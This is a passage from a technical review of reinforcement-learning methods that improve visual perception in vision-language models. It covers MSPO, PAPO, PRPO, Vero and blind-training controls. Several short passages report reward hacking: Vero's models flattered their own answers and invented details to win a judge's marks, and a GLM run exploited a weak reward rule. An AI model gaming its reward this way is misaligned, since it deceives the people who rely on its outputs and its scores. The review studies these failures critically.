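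The gains carried over to other coordinate plots, but not well to other formats. On the 600 named-point pairs, which the researchers had built before the training scenes, pair accuracy rose from 76.8 to 94.8 per cent after 100 steps. In the same run, pair accuracy on the older cued-readout test, which uses a different kind of plot, rose only from 67.3 to 70.7 per cent. A second constructed training set improved cued readout by 15 to 23 points but left named points unchanged. The models seem to learn the skill they practise and apply it to similar pictures.

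### The same images with a caption

A further control kept the real images and added a shortcut to the prompt, a caption of each training image that a 72B model wrote without seeing the question. The untrained 7B model could answer, from such captions alone, 58.0 per cent of discovery questions about scenes with 8 points and 44.5 per cent about scenes with 12.

By step 30, the models trained with and without captions were both answering 97 to 99 per cent of their training questions correctly. But on 20-point scenes with the image alone, the captioned model's discovery score had risen by 12.0 points on average, compared with 32.3 for the model trained without captions. When given captions at test time, the captioned model scored between 61.0 and 65.5 per cent, still below every run trained without them. The captions didn't contain the answer to every training question, so the model probably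 still had to read some values from the image, which may explain the 12-point gain.

The two models earned nearly the same reward and learned different things, although both had the images in front of them. (R1-Onevision and Vision-R1 kept their image descriptions out of the model's prompt, so their models could not take this particular shortcut.)

*Lost in the Grid* (2026) describes a similar comparison with supervised training. An 8B Qwen3-VL model learned from 20,000 questions about positions on a board, with the boards given as images in one run and as text in the other. When tested on images, the image-trained model located positions with 100.0 per cent accuracy and the text-trained model with 20.8 per cent. On boards given as text, they scored 25.8 and 100.0 per cent respectively. Both runs used the same question format and coordinate system, so practice with these doesn't account for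 the difference.

### Mixing constructed and ordinary questions

Ye and colleagues also mixed their constructed questions with ordinary ones from ViRL39K, keeping the total at 7,200 prompts over 30 steps. The table shows the gain in discovery on 20-point scenes in the development set, and percentage accuracy on held-out ViRL39K questions and two public benchmarks. The results for each mixture come from a single run.

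| Share of constructed questions | Discovery gain | ViRL39K | MathVista | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 50.9 | 68.2 | 53.6 |
| None | −1.0 | 54.8 | – | – |
| One third | 27.5 | 51.9 | 69.6 | 54.7 |
| Two thirds | 27.0 | 52.2 | – | – |
| All | 33.0 | 41.9 | 53.2 | 45.7 |

A training mixture with one-third constructed data produced 83 per cent of the full gain and kept ordinary accuracy at the level of the untrained model. However, it raised the ViRL39K score by only 1.0 point, compared with 3.9 points from training on ViRL39K alone.

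Training only on constructed questions lowered all three ordinary scores. On ViRL39K the loss came almost entirely from multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0 to 32.5 per cent. On the remaining questions this model stayed within 5 points of the other three models. The constructed questions never offer options, so the model may have lost the habit of choosing among them more than the ability to interpret images. Ye and colleagues don't check this, but it would explain why a modest share of ordinary questions prevented the loss.

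After 10 steps, the run trained only on constructed prompts had used as many of them as the one-third mixture used in 30. It scored 67.5 on discovery at that point, while the mixture finished at 74.5. The mixture's ordinary questions may have helped a little, or the gain may have come from its 20 extra steps.

### What a model can learn with a frozen encoder

Because the encoder and projector were frozen, the language model received the same visual tokens for each plot before and after training. Those tokens must already have encoded the positions of the points, at least well enough for 87.5 per cent accuracy, and the language model learned to extract the positions.

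Other evidence suggests that models leave much of this information unused. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect whether a model's internal vectors contain the evidence for an object's colour, material or shape, then applied them to questions the model had answered wrongly. For the 7B Qwen2.5-VL, they estimate that the evidence was present in 70.0 per cent of the errors, and in at least 61.0 per cent after allowing for the probe's mistakes. The lower bound depends on an assumption about how the probe responds to highlighted or blurred objects. Colours and shapes may survive encoding better than exact positions do.

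Reinforcement learning seems to make such information easier to reach. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained the 3B Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO in four simple environments, including a game about crossing a frozen lake drawn as a grid. They probed the model at eleven points during training. In the lake game, a probe on the encoder's output stayed between 65.6 and 68.9 per cent accurate, while a probe on a middle layer of the language model rose from 80.6 to 91.7 per cent. The middle layer scored higher from the start, although all its information about the picture comes from the encoder. The probes therefore measure how easy the information is to extract, not how much there is.

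They suggest that the trained model pays more attention to the image. The average attention per image token rose only from 0.340 to 0.358 times the overall average. When they artificially increased attention to the image in the untrained model, accuracy on questions about the lake rose from 28.9 to 33.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on such questions by up to about 11 points, so attention is probably only part of the explanation.

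Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in three projects. Their vision score counts questions that a model gets right with the real image and wrong with a black one, and it fell in two of the three projects. A second score counts mathematics questions that the model gets right both from the image and from a written description of it. This score rose by 3 to 8 points in all three. They argue that the improvement depends on changes to the last third of the language model's layers. Their own test supports this only weakly, because a model trained with those layers frozen still gained 6 of the 8 points on the second score.

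None of this shows that freezing the encoder is better. Song and colleagues found that training does change an unfrozen encoder, and Ye and colleagues never trained on the constructed scenes with the encoder unfrozen. Their models might have exceeded 87.5 per cent if the encoder had been able to learn to record positions more precisely.

### Synthetic plots and one family of models

Coordinate plots suit this experiment because a program can record every fact in them and change one at a time. The *Same Reward, Different Skills* experiments don't include training on constructed questions about photographs. According to Ye and colleagues, two tasks from other groups come closer to that. ViCrit plants a small error in a human-written description of an image and rewards the model for locating it, and Visual Jigsaw rewards the model for putting shuffled pieces of an image back in order. Neither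 project trained a blind control, so it isn't clear how much of their benchmark gains came from the images.

All of the trained models were also versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The 3B model improved more slowly on the same scenes, rising from 24.5 to 54.5 per cent on 20-point discovery after 30 steps, while the 7B model rose from 47.0 to 80.0. Ye and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and InternVL3 but did not train them further. These two models' pair accuracy on named points was 33.3 and 68.1 per cent with the images and zero without them, so they also need the images to answer, but nobody has shown that the training would work on them.

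## Module-specific policy optimization: rewarding perception separately from the answer

Ye and colleagues changed the questions so that a model has to look at the image to earn the reward. Other groups keep ordinary questions and add a separate training signal for what the model reads from the image. Visionary-R1 does this by scoring the model's description of the image, and Thinking with Visual Grounding by scoring the regions the model cites. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (Cho, Park and Park, 2026) introduces Module-Specific Policy Optimization (MSPO), which uses different signals to train different parts of the network.

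### One reward for three parts of the model

Suppose a diagram shows a right triangle with its shorter sides labelled 6 and 8, and the question asks for the longest side, which is 10. The model gives four answers.

| Answer | What it reads | What it does next | Result | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 and 8 | Applies Pythagoras's theorem | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 and 8 | Adds the two numbers | 14 | −1 |
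| C | 6 and 3 | Applies Pythagoras's theorem | 6.7 | −1 |
| D | 6 and 3 | Guesses a familiar triangle | 10 | 1 |

GRPO therefore penalises the correctly read 8 in B and reinforces the misread 3 in D. If the whole model is trainable, the same advantages update the vision encoder, the projector and the language model. After B, training adjusts the encoder so that the model is less likely to read the 8 correctly. After C, it makes the language model less likely to apply the right theorem. Cho and colleagues call this Module-Level Credit Entanglement.

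In their own experiments, freezing the encoder of the 3B Qwen2.5-VL during GRPO raised its average score on seven benchmarks from 35.2 to 35.9, which suggests that answer-based updates to the encoder did slightly more harm than good.

### How MSPO separates the signals

1. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, writes a checklist of short questions about each diagram, such as what number labels an angle or whether a right-angle mark sits at a certain corner. The prompt excludes facts that the problem text gives, facts that need calculation and facts that the solution doesn't use.
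2. The model solves the problem 12 times. Separately, it answers every checklist question 12 times. One answer to each question on the list makes up a trial.
3. A trial passes if more than 70 per cent of its answers are correct. Its reward is positive if it passes and negative if it fails.
4. The size of the reward depends on how clearly the trial falls on one side of the threshold.

For the last step, let s be the number of correct answers out of K, and let p be the probability that the model's underlying accuracy exceeds 0.7. MSPO treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand, so the accuracy follows a Beta(s + 1, K − s + 1) distribution once the answers are in. The reward is

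±|2p − 1|

MSPO then normalises the rewards across the 12 trials, as GRPO does. If the result has the opposite sign to the reward, MSPO sets it to 0, so it never penalises a trial that passed. Finally, it multiplies the result by 0.9 × √(u(1 − u)), where u is the share of correct answers to the main problem. This factor is largest when half of those answers are correct, and 0 when all or none are.

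The table works through a checklist of four questions for a problem that the model solves half the time.

| Correct answers | Number of trials | Reward | Normalised | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 6 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 0.06 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 3 | −0.67 | −1.48 | −0.67 |

A checklist of three questions is stricter, since two correct answers out of three is below 70 per cent.

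A single training step uses both signals. The checklist answers update only the encoder, and the answers to the main problem update only the projector and the language model.

### Results on Geometry3K and beyond

Cho and colleagues trained every method for one pass through Geometry3K, which took 16 steps. PAPO and VPPO compare the model's predictions for the original image with its predictions for a partly blacked-out copy, and favour responses that depend on the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

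| Method | 3B, Geometry3K | 3B, seven benchmarks | 7B, Geometry3K | 7B, seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.1 | 33.6 | 38.9 | 40.9 |
| GRPO | 30.8 | 35.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 |
| PAPO | 30.5 | 35.5 | 37.6 | 41.1 |
| VPPO | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.8 | 42.0 |
| MSPO | 31.1 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 44.0 |

On Geometry3K itself, the smaller model solved two more of the 601 problems with MSPO than with GRPO, and the larger model solved seven more, differences that could be chance. MSPO's two-point lead on the seven benchmarks is more convincing, because they contain thousands of questions and MSPO came first in 13 of the 14 comparisons.

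The typical gain may be smaller than two points. Cho and colleagues tried 35 combinations of the threshold and the 0.9 scaling factor. All of them beat GRPO, but their median average score was 36.1, only 0.9 points above GRPO. The training was also very short. GRPO added 3.7 points on Geometry3K in these runs, compared with 23.8 in Ye and colleagues' 100-step runs with a model of the same size, so it isn't clear that the lead would remain after longer training.

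The 3B model answered 943 checklist questions about unseen problems, 12 times each. After MSPO, 7,084 of its answers were correct (62.6 per cent), 175 more than after PAPO (1.5 percentage points). MSPO training had also included questions of this form, while training with the other methods had not.

#### Is a misreading the encoder's fault?

Cho and colleagues also tried sending the signals to different parts of the 3B model.

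| Encoder learns from | Projector learns from | Language model learns from | Seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Answers | Answers | 35.2 |
| Nothing (frozen) | Answers | Answers | 35.9 |
| Both | Answers | Answers | 36.1 |
| Both | Both | Both | 34.0 |
| Checklists | Checklists | Answers | 35.4 |
| Checklists | Answers | Answers | 37.2 |

About a third of MSPO's gain over GRPO is available just from freezing the encoder. The checklists supply the other 1.3 points.

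MSPO assumes that a wrong checklist answer comes from the encoder, but the language model may have caused the error. Ye and colleagues' model learned to read coordinates much better with its encoder frozen, and Veikherman and colleagues found that the visual evidence was usually present inside models that answered wrongly. The table supports training the modules separately in practice, since training the whole model on the checklists made it worse than GRPO. But checklist answers are short and contain no explanation, so training on them may have made the language model worse at long reasoning.

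#### Flipping the checklist answers

Cho and colleagues tested whether the model's reasoning agrees with its checklist answers. They removed the image and gave the model either its own checklist answers or flipped ones, with Yes and No swapped and numbers changed by one. They then measured the probability the model assigned to each token of the finished solutions.

Flipping the answers shifted predictions more than 17 times as much for the 3 per cent of tokens that had depended most on the image as for the other tokens. The original checklist made these image-dependent tokens about 46 per cent more probable and gave the better fit in 239 of 282 problems.

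The solutions and the checklist answers are therefore consistent with each other, but the test doesn't show that better reading caused the better answers. A solution that contains an 8 will look less likely after a note that contains a 9, whatever the training method, and Cho and colleagues give no matching figures for GRPO.

#### Costs

MSPO took about 26 minutes longer per step than GRPO with the 3B model, or roughly seven hours over the whole run. Cho and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need to prepare checklists for every new dataset. Checklist quality also matters. The average fell from 37.2 to 36.0 with an earlier project's prompt, which allowed questions that the text already answers.

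### Other ways to credit perception

#### PAPO: comparing predictions with and without the image

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 mistakes that a 3B model made after GRPO and attributed 67 per cent of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, keeps the usual reward and adds a term to the training objective. The model computes the probability of its response with the full image and again with 60 per cent of the image patches masked. If r is the first probability divided by the second, training maximises

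r − log r − 1

This expression has the same form as GRPO's drift penalty but the opposite purpose. If the token "8" has a probability of 0.9 with the full image and 0.3 with most of the image removed, r is 3 and the term is 0.90. For a word like "therefore", which is equally likely either way, the term is 0.

PAPO's perception term measures how much the model depends on the image, not whether it reads the image correctly. A wrong reading can depend on the image as much as a correct one, and PAPO applies the term to both right and wrong answers. Because the term has no upper limit, the model can also exploit it. When Wang and colleagues doubled its weight from 0.02 to 0.04, the 3B model's average fell from 49.9 to 34.4. At lower weights, an extra penalty on uncertain predictions prevented such collapses.

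The 7B model averaged 61.7 on nine tests when trained with PAPO, compared with 58.8 with GRPO. About three-fifths of that gain came from one counting test, where the score rose from 73.9 to 89.8.

#### PRPO: different weights for different tokens

PAPO treats all tokens alike, but in *PRPO*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) change the advantage token by token. They measure how much the model's prediction for a token shifts when they black out much of the image, and how much it shifts when they add faint noise. If the prediction shifts in the first case but not the second, the token probably rests on something the model can see reliably. The token's score is roughly the first shift minus the second, with a minimum of 0. An S-shaped function turns the score into a weight between 0.1 and 4, and PRPO multiplies the answer's advantage by this weight.

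For answer C in the triangle example, this correctly concentrates the penalty on the misread 3. For answer B, it penalises the correctly read 8 more than the faulty addition, because the advantage still comes from the final answer. Li and colleagues don't discuss this consequence of the formula. The method depends on correct readings leading to correct answers more often than not.

PRPO raised the 7B model's average on eight tests to 62.5, compared with 56.9 for GRPO and 60.8 for VPPO. Part of the lead over GRPO may come from DAPO, the related algorithm that PRPO builds on.

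#### Perception-R1: checking stated facts

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) reward correct readings directly in the other system called *Perception-R1*. Gemini 2.5 Pro first solved the Geometry3K training problems, and a text model extracted the visual facts, such as the length of a side, from the correct solutions. This gave 1,442 problems with lists of facts. During training, a 32B language model checks which of the listed facts appear in each response, and the fraction that appear becomes an extra reward. Answer B now scores higher than answer C, although the extra reward also reinforces B's faulty addition.

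Their main evidence is a comparison of the 7B model's perception on 50 MathVista problems before and after training. When training rewarded only the answer and format, perception changed on six problems, four in one direction and two in the other, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.69). When training also rewarded perception, it improved on ten problems and worsened on two (p = 0.04). Fifty problems are too few to show that ordinary training has no effect on perception, but the second result is some evidence that the extra reward improves it.

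The method needs a good judge. With a 7B judge, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off, and the trained model scored below the untrained one on MathVerse and MathVision. In Cho and colleagues' short runs, the method scored slightly lower on average than GRPO at both model sizes, so its advantage may depend on the training setup.

#### ThinkWise: perception and length together

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkWise*, reward a correct answer more if the model paid more attention to the image early in its response. They combine this with a reward for length:

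| Attention to the image | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Favours a shorter response | Favours a longer response, especially on hard problems |
| Weak | Penalises a long response | No length reward |

ThinkWise scored on average 4.1 points higher than PAPO with the 3B model and 2.1 points higher with the 7B model, and its responses were 16.8 per cent shorter. Zhou and colleagues say that their signal does not measure whether the perception is correct. It also compares each response only with others to the same question, so if all of them make little use of the image, most will still count as attentive.

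### The missing blind control

None of the five projects reports blind training among its main experiments. The closest test, in PAPO, adds random-noise images to text-only questions. It shows that the trained model can cope with a useless picture, but it does not show where the model's gains came from.

The omission matters because models can improve by training on such data without seeing the images. MSPO and Perception-R1 train on Geometry3K, where Ye and colleagues got at least half of the normal gain from grey images. PAPO, PRPO and ThinkWise train on ViRL39K. Xiang and colleagues found large blind gains after training on a filtered version of it, including on MathVerse and MMK12, two benchmarks that all three projects report. Gains over an untrained model are therefore weak evidence of better perception. PRPO's headline gain for the 3B model is 23.3 points, but GRPO alone produced 16.2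 of them.

The smaller leads over GRPO are better evidence, but they could come from steadier training or from less damage to the encoder. Training on blank images wouldn't settle this for PAPO or PRPO. Masking an already black image changes nothing, so PAPO's extra term would be 0 and PRPO would give every token the same weight. A more useful control would pair each question with an unrelated image, which keeps the extra signal active but removes the relevant information.

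MSPO allows a cleaner test because it uses the image in two separate places. Its checklists nearly meet the condition that *Same Reward, Different Skills* sets for visual training, since a model can rarely name a label it can't see, although it can guess yes-or-no answers. Researchers could black out the images for the main problems but keep them for the checklists, then do the reverse. If the score held up in the first run and fell in the second, the language model would have gained mostly from practice on the text, and the encoder would have learned from the diagrams.

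## Vero: one training recipe for many kinds of visual task

In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models on one category of visual task at a time and measured the effect on the others. If training on one kind of task, such as drawing boxes, also improves performance on other kinds, a developer could train on whichever task is easiest to check. Otherwise, the training data must include every task that users care about, and each task probably needs its own reward.

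Generalising can mean three things. A model may handle new images while the question stays the same, for example by counting objects in a different kind of scene. It may handle new types of question, which need steps it never practised. Or it may handle new output formats, such as writing a paragraph after training only on numerical answers.

### Six categories, ten reward rules

Sarch and colleagues began with more than 250 public datasets. They dropped most of those with few examples, small images or yes-or-no questions, read about 50 examples from each of the rest, and kept 59. A large Qwen model then removed individual questions that were vague, had nothing to do with the image or had no answer that a rule could check. One of these asked for an exact percentage, 20.76, from a pie chart with no numbers on it. The finished collection, Vero-600K, has 100,000 questions in each of six categories:

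- charts, tables, documents and infographics
- science, mathematics and medical images (STEM)
- spatial relations and actions, including games, image puzzles and steps on a web page
- knowledge and recognition, such as naming a bird
- grounding, counting and searching for small objects
- captions and following written instructions

The answers take many forms, so the software sends each one to the rule for its type.

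| Type of answer | How the rule scores it |
|---|---|
| Short text, number, option letter, or any entry on a list of accepted answers (four rules) | 1 for a match, otherwise 0 |
| Sequence, such as the order of shuffled image pieces | 1 for the exact order, much less for the right items in the wrong order |
| Boxes | Pairs boxes with the Hungarian algorithm, then uses IoU and F1 |
| Click on a screen | 1 if the point falls inside the correct box |
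| Action on a web page | Share of the action's fields that are correct |
| Text that must obey instructions | Share of the instructions obeyed |
| Caption or open-ended reply | A language model gives a mark from 1 to 10 |

The total reward is 0.8 times this score plus 0.2 times the format reward, minus a penalty for answers near the length limit.

Vero trains on all its task categories in a single run, but its reward relies on ten rules that make assumptions about what an answer looks like. When Sarch and colleagues replaced all ten with a standard checker for mathematical answers, the 7B Qwen2.5-VL averaged 51.8 on their benchmarks, compared with 57.2 under the original rules and 52.4 before training. The change lowered scores by less than a point each on charts and STEM, but by 4.0 points on grounding and 36.3 on the captions and instructions category.

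Vero trains with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO. GRPO limits how far training can move the probability of each token, while GSPO limits the average movement over the whole answer. In Vero, raising the probability of a good answer brings no further benefit once its average token is 0.04 per cent more likely, which makes a 1,000-token answer about one and a half times as likely overall. The model samples eight answers to each question, and training makes one pass through the data, with no cold start and no penalty for drifting from the original model. In shorter runs, the choice of algorithm made little difference, with GSPO averaging 54.7 and GRPO and DAPO both averaging 54.3.

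### Results against other open models

Training with Vero raised five instruction-tuned models' average scores on 30 benchmarks by 2.9 to 5.4 points. The 7B Qwen2.5-VL rose from 52.9 to 57.8. The 8B Qwen3-VL (Instruct) rose from 60.7 to 66.1, which is 3.8 points above the reasoning version trained by its developers. Qwen3.5-9B reached the highest score, rising from 71.5 to 74.4.

Seven of the 30 benchmarks come from the same datasets or projects as parts of Vero-600K. For the 7B Qwen2.5-VL, the average gain was 7.0 points on those seven and 4.3 on the other 23, so the recipe also helps on benchmarks from other sources, but less. The overlap matters most in the spatial category. The score on GameQA, which has questions about games and also supplied training data, rose by 19.2 points, while the other four spatial benchmarks rose by 0.7 on average.

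OpenMMReasoner, another open project, also started from the 7B Qwen2.5-VL, but its training data was mostly visual mathematics. It scored 52.0 on STEM, above Vero's 46.4, but it scored below the starting model on grounding, counting and search (46.0 against 51.1) and on captions and instructions (47.8 against 64.8). Vero improved on the starting model in all six categories.

SFT on Vero-600K raised the 7B model's average from 52.4 to only 52.8, compared with 57.2 for reinforcement learning. As in the Visual-RFT comparison, the SFT model answered without reasoning.

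### Training on one category at a time

For the transfer experiment, Sarch and colleagues trained a separate model on each category's 100,000 questions and tested each model on all six categories. They trained another model on a mixture of the six, also with 100,000 questions in total. The table shows the change in points from the untrained model. Ranges in the table cover several training or test categories.

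| Training data | Tested on | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial and action | STEM | +3.5 | +6.6 |
| STEM | Charts | – | +3.6 |
| Charts | Grounding, counting and search | −3.2 | −0.8 to −5.1 |
| STEM | Grounding, counting and search | −3.3 | −0.8 to −5.1 |
| Spatial and action | Grounding, counting and search | −4.3 | −0.8 to −5.1 |
| Captions and instructions | Each of the other five | −2.1 to −7.7 | – |
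| Any other single category | Captions and instructions | −15.8 to −35.5 | −6.9 to −13.9 |
| Mixture of all six | Each of the six | +0.3 to +4.2 | +1.9 to +5.2 |

Training on one category of task usually didn't improve scores in the others, and scores for grounding and captions usually fell. But training on spatial tasks, which included games, puzzles and web pages, raised the Qwen3-VL model's STEM score by 6.6 points, more than the mixture of the same size raised any category. That was about as much as the 6.7 points gained from the full 600,000 questions, 100,000 of which were about STEM. Sarch and colleagues' conclusion that "training on a single task category does not generalize" to other visual abilities is therefore too strong.

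Training on the mixture avoided all of these losses, which is useful for building a general model. But its gains aren't evidence of transfer, because the mixture contained questions from every category in the test, roughly 17,000 of each. A better test of transfer is to train on several categories and leave one out. Two of the ablations do this, with opposite results.

In one experiment, Sarch and colleagues removed the knowledge and recognition category from a five-category training mixture and divided its share among the other four. The table shows the gains for the 8B Qwen3-VL model.

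| Training mixture | Charts | STEM | Spatial | Knowledge | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | +8.6 | +6.2 | +5.6 | +1.8 | +5.6 |
| Without knowledge | +6.4 | +6.5 | +4.8 | +1.9 | +4.7 |

The knowledge score rose just as much without any knowledge questions in training, so training on other tasks can produce all of a category's gain. But the gain was small, and Sarch and colleagues chose this category because it had gained least. Three of the other four categories did worse even though they had more training questions.

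In the other ablation, the 7B Qwen2.5-VL trained on 500,000 questions from every category except captions and instructions. Its score in the missing category fell from 64.8 to 26.8 because it gave terse answers to every request. Better instructions in the system prompt and a marked place for short final answers raised the score to 47.7. This recovered more than half of the loss without any training on captions, which suggests that the model's style of answering had mostly caused the drop and that it could still recognise what was in the image. Adding the missing category to the training data raised the score to 70.6, above the original 64.8.

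That last step depends on the language model that marks captions. In early runs, the models being trained learned to praise their own answers and to invent details, such as a 15-pixel gap between two fields on a login screen. Sarch and colleagues told the judge to give the lowest mark to any answer that comments on its own quality, and report that this was enough. The instruction should stop the self-praise, but invented details are harder to catch because the judge never receives the image and can only compare the answer with a reference.

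### Does each category need its own way of reasoning?

Sarch and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in the reasoning that each category encourages. When they trained the 8B Qwen3-VL on one category at a time and tested it on questions from that category, its reasoning averaged 1,983 words for spatial questions, 1,593 for charts, 1,576 for STEM, 414 for captions, 125 for grounding and 76 for knowledge.

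These lengths fit the transfer results fairly well. Spatial, STEM and chart questions all produce long reasoning, and the gains that transferred between categories were among these three. Grounding produces short reasoning, and training on any of those three categories lowered its score. The grounding results also agree with the earlier evidence that written reasoning rarely helps a model find something the prompt names.

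They also had a language model check the reasoning for 34 behaviours. After STEM training, 48 per cent of the Qwen3-VL model's responses contained backtracking (abandoning a line of thought and returning to an earlier step), compared with an average of 27 per cent across training categories. After grounding training, 49 per cent of responses showed the model assessing what it knew or could solve, compared with an average of 73 per cent.

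It is less clear that such behaviours cause the losses. The 7B Qwen2.5-VL backtracked in only about 1 per cent of its responses, whatever it had trained on, yet STEM training still lowered its grounding score by 3.3 points. Sarch and colleagues also extracted named skills from the reasoning and trained a simple classifier to predict which category each skill came from. It was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. But a skill such as "apply triangle angle sum" reveals the subject of the question, so the classifier may be sorting topics more than styles of reasoning. The skills still varied with the training data when they compared models on questions from the same category, which is better evidence of a difference in reasoning. They call the whole analysis descriptive, not causal.

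The experiments also lack a blind control, so some of the gain from spatial tasks to STEM may not depend on seeing the images.

### Grounding rewards in released models

Developers of general-purpose open models were already mixing tasks in this way in 2025. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7B model from Xiaomi whose final training stage combined visual mathematics, text mathematics, grounding and counting with requests whose responses were scored by learned reward models. As in Vero, software chooses the reward according to the task. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there is no format reward.

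For boxes, Xiaomi used generalised IoU:

GIoU = IoU − (C − U) / C

Here U is the total area that the two boxes cover and C is the area of the smallest box that encloses both. Suppose the true box is 10 wide and 10 high, and the model draws a box of the same size to its right, with a gap of 10 between them. The IoU is 0, U is 200 and C is 300, so the GIoU is −1/3. If the two boxes touch, C is 200 and the GIoU is 0. A near miss therefore scores higher than a wide one, which gives GRPO a training signal even when every answer misses.

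This stage raised accuracy on RefCOCO from 85.7 to 89.6. On the two counting tests, it raised CountBench from 87.0 to 90.4 but left PixmoCount at 79.4. Because the stage used all the rewards together, these figures don't show how much the grounding reward contributed.

When tasks are trained together, a weak reward rule for one can also harm the others. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a run with a good rule for STEM answers but a weak one for questions about several images. The model found shortcuts that exploited the weak rule. After step 150, its STEM reward stopped growing, and its scores dropped sharply on MathVista and two other benchmarks that test STEM. The developers concluded that one bad rule can ruin training in every domain. They also turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones to remove lucky guesses, and Xiaomi did the same where the answer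 was a number or formula.

Some newer work gives boxes a much smaller role. *Look Before You Reason* (October 2026) adds a small bonus when a response to a grounding or spatial question contains a readable box. The extra terms can't raise a correct answer's reward above 1, so a good box doesn't increase it.

The same kind of reward works for locating events in video. Xiaomi's model takes a description of an event and returns a start and end time. The reward is the time the predicted and true segments share, divided by the total time they cover. If the event runs from 0:10 to 0:20 and the model answers 0:15 to 0:25, the segments share 5 seconds and cover 15, so the reward is 1/3. During the reinforcement stage, the average overlap on Charades-STA, which tests this task, rose from 38.5 to 50.0 per cent, the largest gain on any of Xiaomi's video tests. Video-MME, a general test of video understanding,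 rose only from 66.9 to 67.4, while EgoSchema fell from 60.4 to 59.6 and Video-MMMU, which tests learning from educational videos, fell from 53.1 to 43.3. Practice at locating events evidently didn't improve the model's general understanding of video. Vero's training data contains no video, so we can't tell from it whether a broader mixture would have helped.

### New images, new questions and new formats

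Evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is strongest for new images. *Reason-RFT* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2-VL separately on three tasks, then tested each model on images that differed from those in training. The counting model trained on simple coloured blocks and was tested on scenes with more complex objects. The geometry model was tested on problems from another source. The third model had to list the changes between two pictures of a scene, and in its test the picture taken after the changes came from a different camera position. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 7B model. The last column covers the quarter of the counting test that mixes addition and subtraction, a type of question that didn't appear in training.

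| 7B model | Counting, new scenes | Geometry, new source | Changes, left-hand view | Counting, new question type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.1 | 43.9 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| SFT on answers | 33.9 | 25.4 | 54.3 | 8.0 |
| SFT on written reasoning | 42.4 | 33.0 | 47.9 | 33.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 53.0 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 21.2 |
| SFT on written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 51.0 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 35.6 |

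Both models trained with reinforcement learning beat both SFT models on new images in all three tasks. Tan and colleagues call this cross-task generalisation, but each model was trained and tested on the same task. The later conference abstract of *Reason-RFT* claims robustness "under domain shifts", which is closer to what they tested.

A detail of the reward rule can limit even this kind of transfer, as Tan and colleagues found in their third task. A step in the answer names a change, an object and a value, such as a new colour. When they gave partial credit for partly correct steps, the 2B model's score rose from 74.6 to 79.2 on the camera position used in training but fell from 64.1 to 56.4 on the left-hand view. The 7B model showed the same pattern.

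A developer can also deliberately build an assumption about the images into training. Cao, Chen and colleagues did this for satellite and medical images (2026, *Learning Domain Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*). A satellite photograph shows the same place whichever way up it is, so they penalised predictions that changed when the image was rotated. They also multiplied each answer's advantage by 1 − D, where D, between 0 and 1, measures how much the predictions change. With eight labelled images per category, the 3B Qwen2.5-VL averaged 32.3 per cent on six satellite datasets, compared with 28.5 for Visual-RFT, 25.5 for SFT and 16.0 before training. Stating the rotation rule in the prompt had no effect, and ordinary data augmentation added only 0.1 points to Visual-RFT on the one dataset where they tried it.

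For medical images the built-in assumption was symmetry, and the gain was smaller, from 24.4 per cent with Visual-RFT to 26.8 per cent. On OrganAMNIST, which has 11 classes, the model scored 13.3 per cent, not far above guessing. Symmetry is a doubtful assumption for this dataset, because it has separate classes for the left and right kidney, and a mirror image swaps them. All of these tests use the same question and categories as the training, so they too measure generalisation to new images.

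The evidence on new types of question is mixed. In Reason-RFT, models learned to mix addition and subtraction mainly from SFT on written reasoning, which raised the 7B model's score from 4.8 to 33.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning then added 2.0 points. It lowered the 2B model's score from 36.8 to 28.4 per cent, and without SFT that model reached only 5.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning did better when the new questions were close to the old ones, as when VLM-R1 went from plain phrases to LISA's indirect questions, or when the coordinate models named and read points in ways they hadn't practised. Vero's gain on STEM questions from training on spatial tasks is the most distant transfer of these, but it was measured without a blind control.

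The evidence on transfer to new output formats is mostly negative. Vero's models got much worse at writing captions and following instructions, and usually at grounding, unless they were trained on those tasks. Even a small change of format can require a new reward. *PointRL* (2026) trains models to mark objects with points instead of boxes. Its reward has to accept any point on the object, ignore the order of the points, check their number and stop the model from marking the same object twice.
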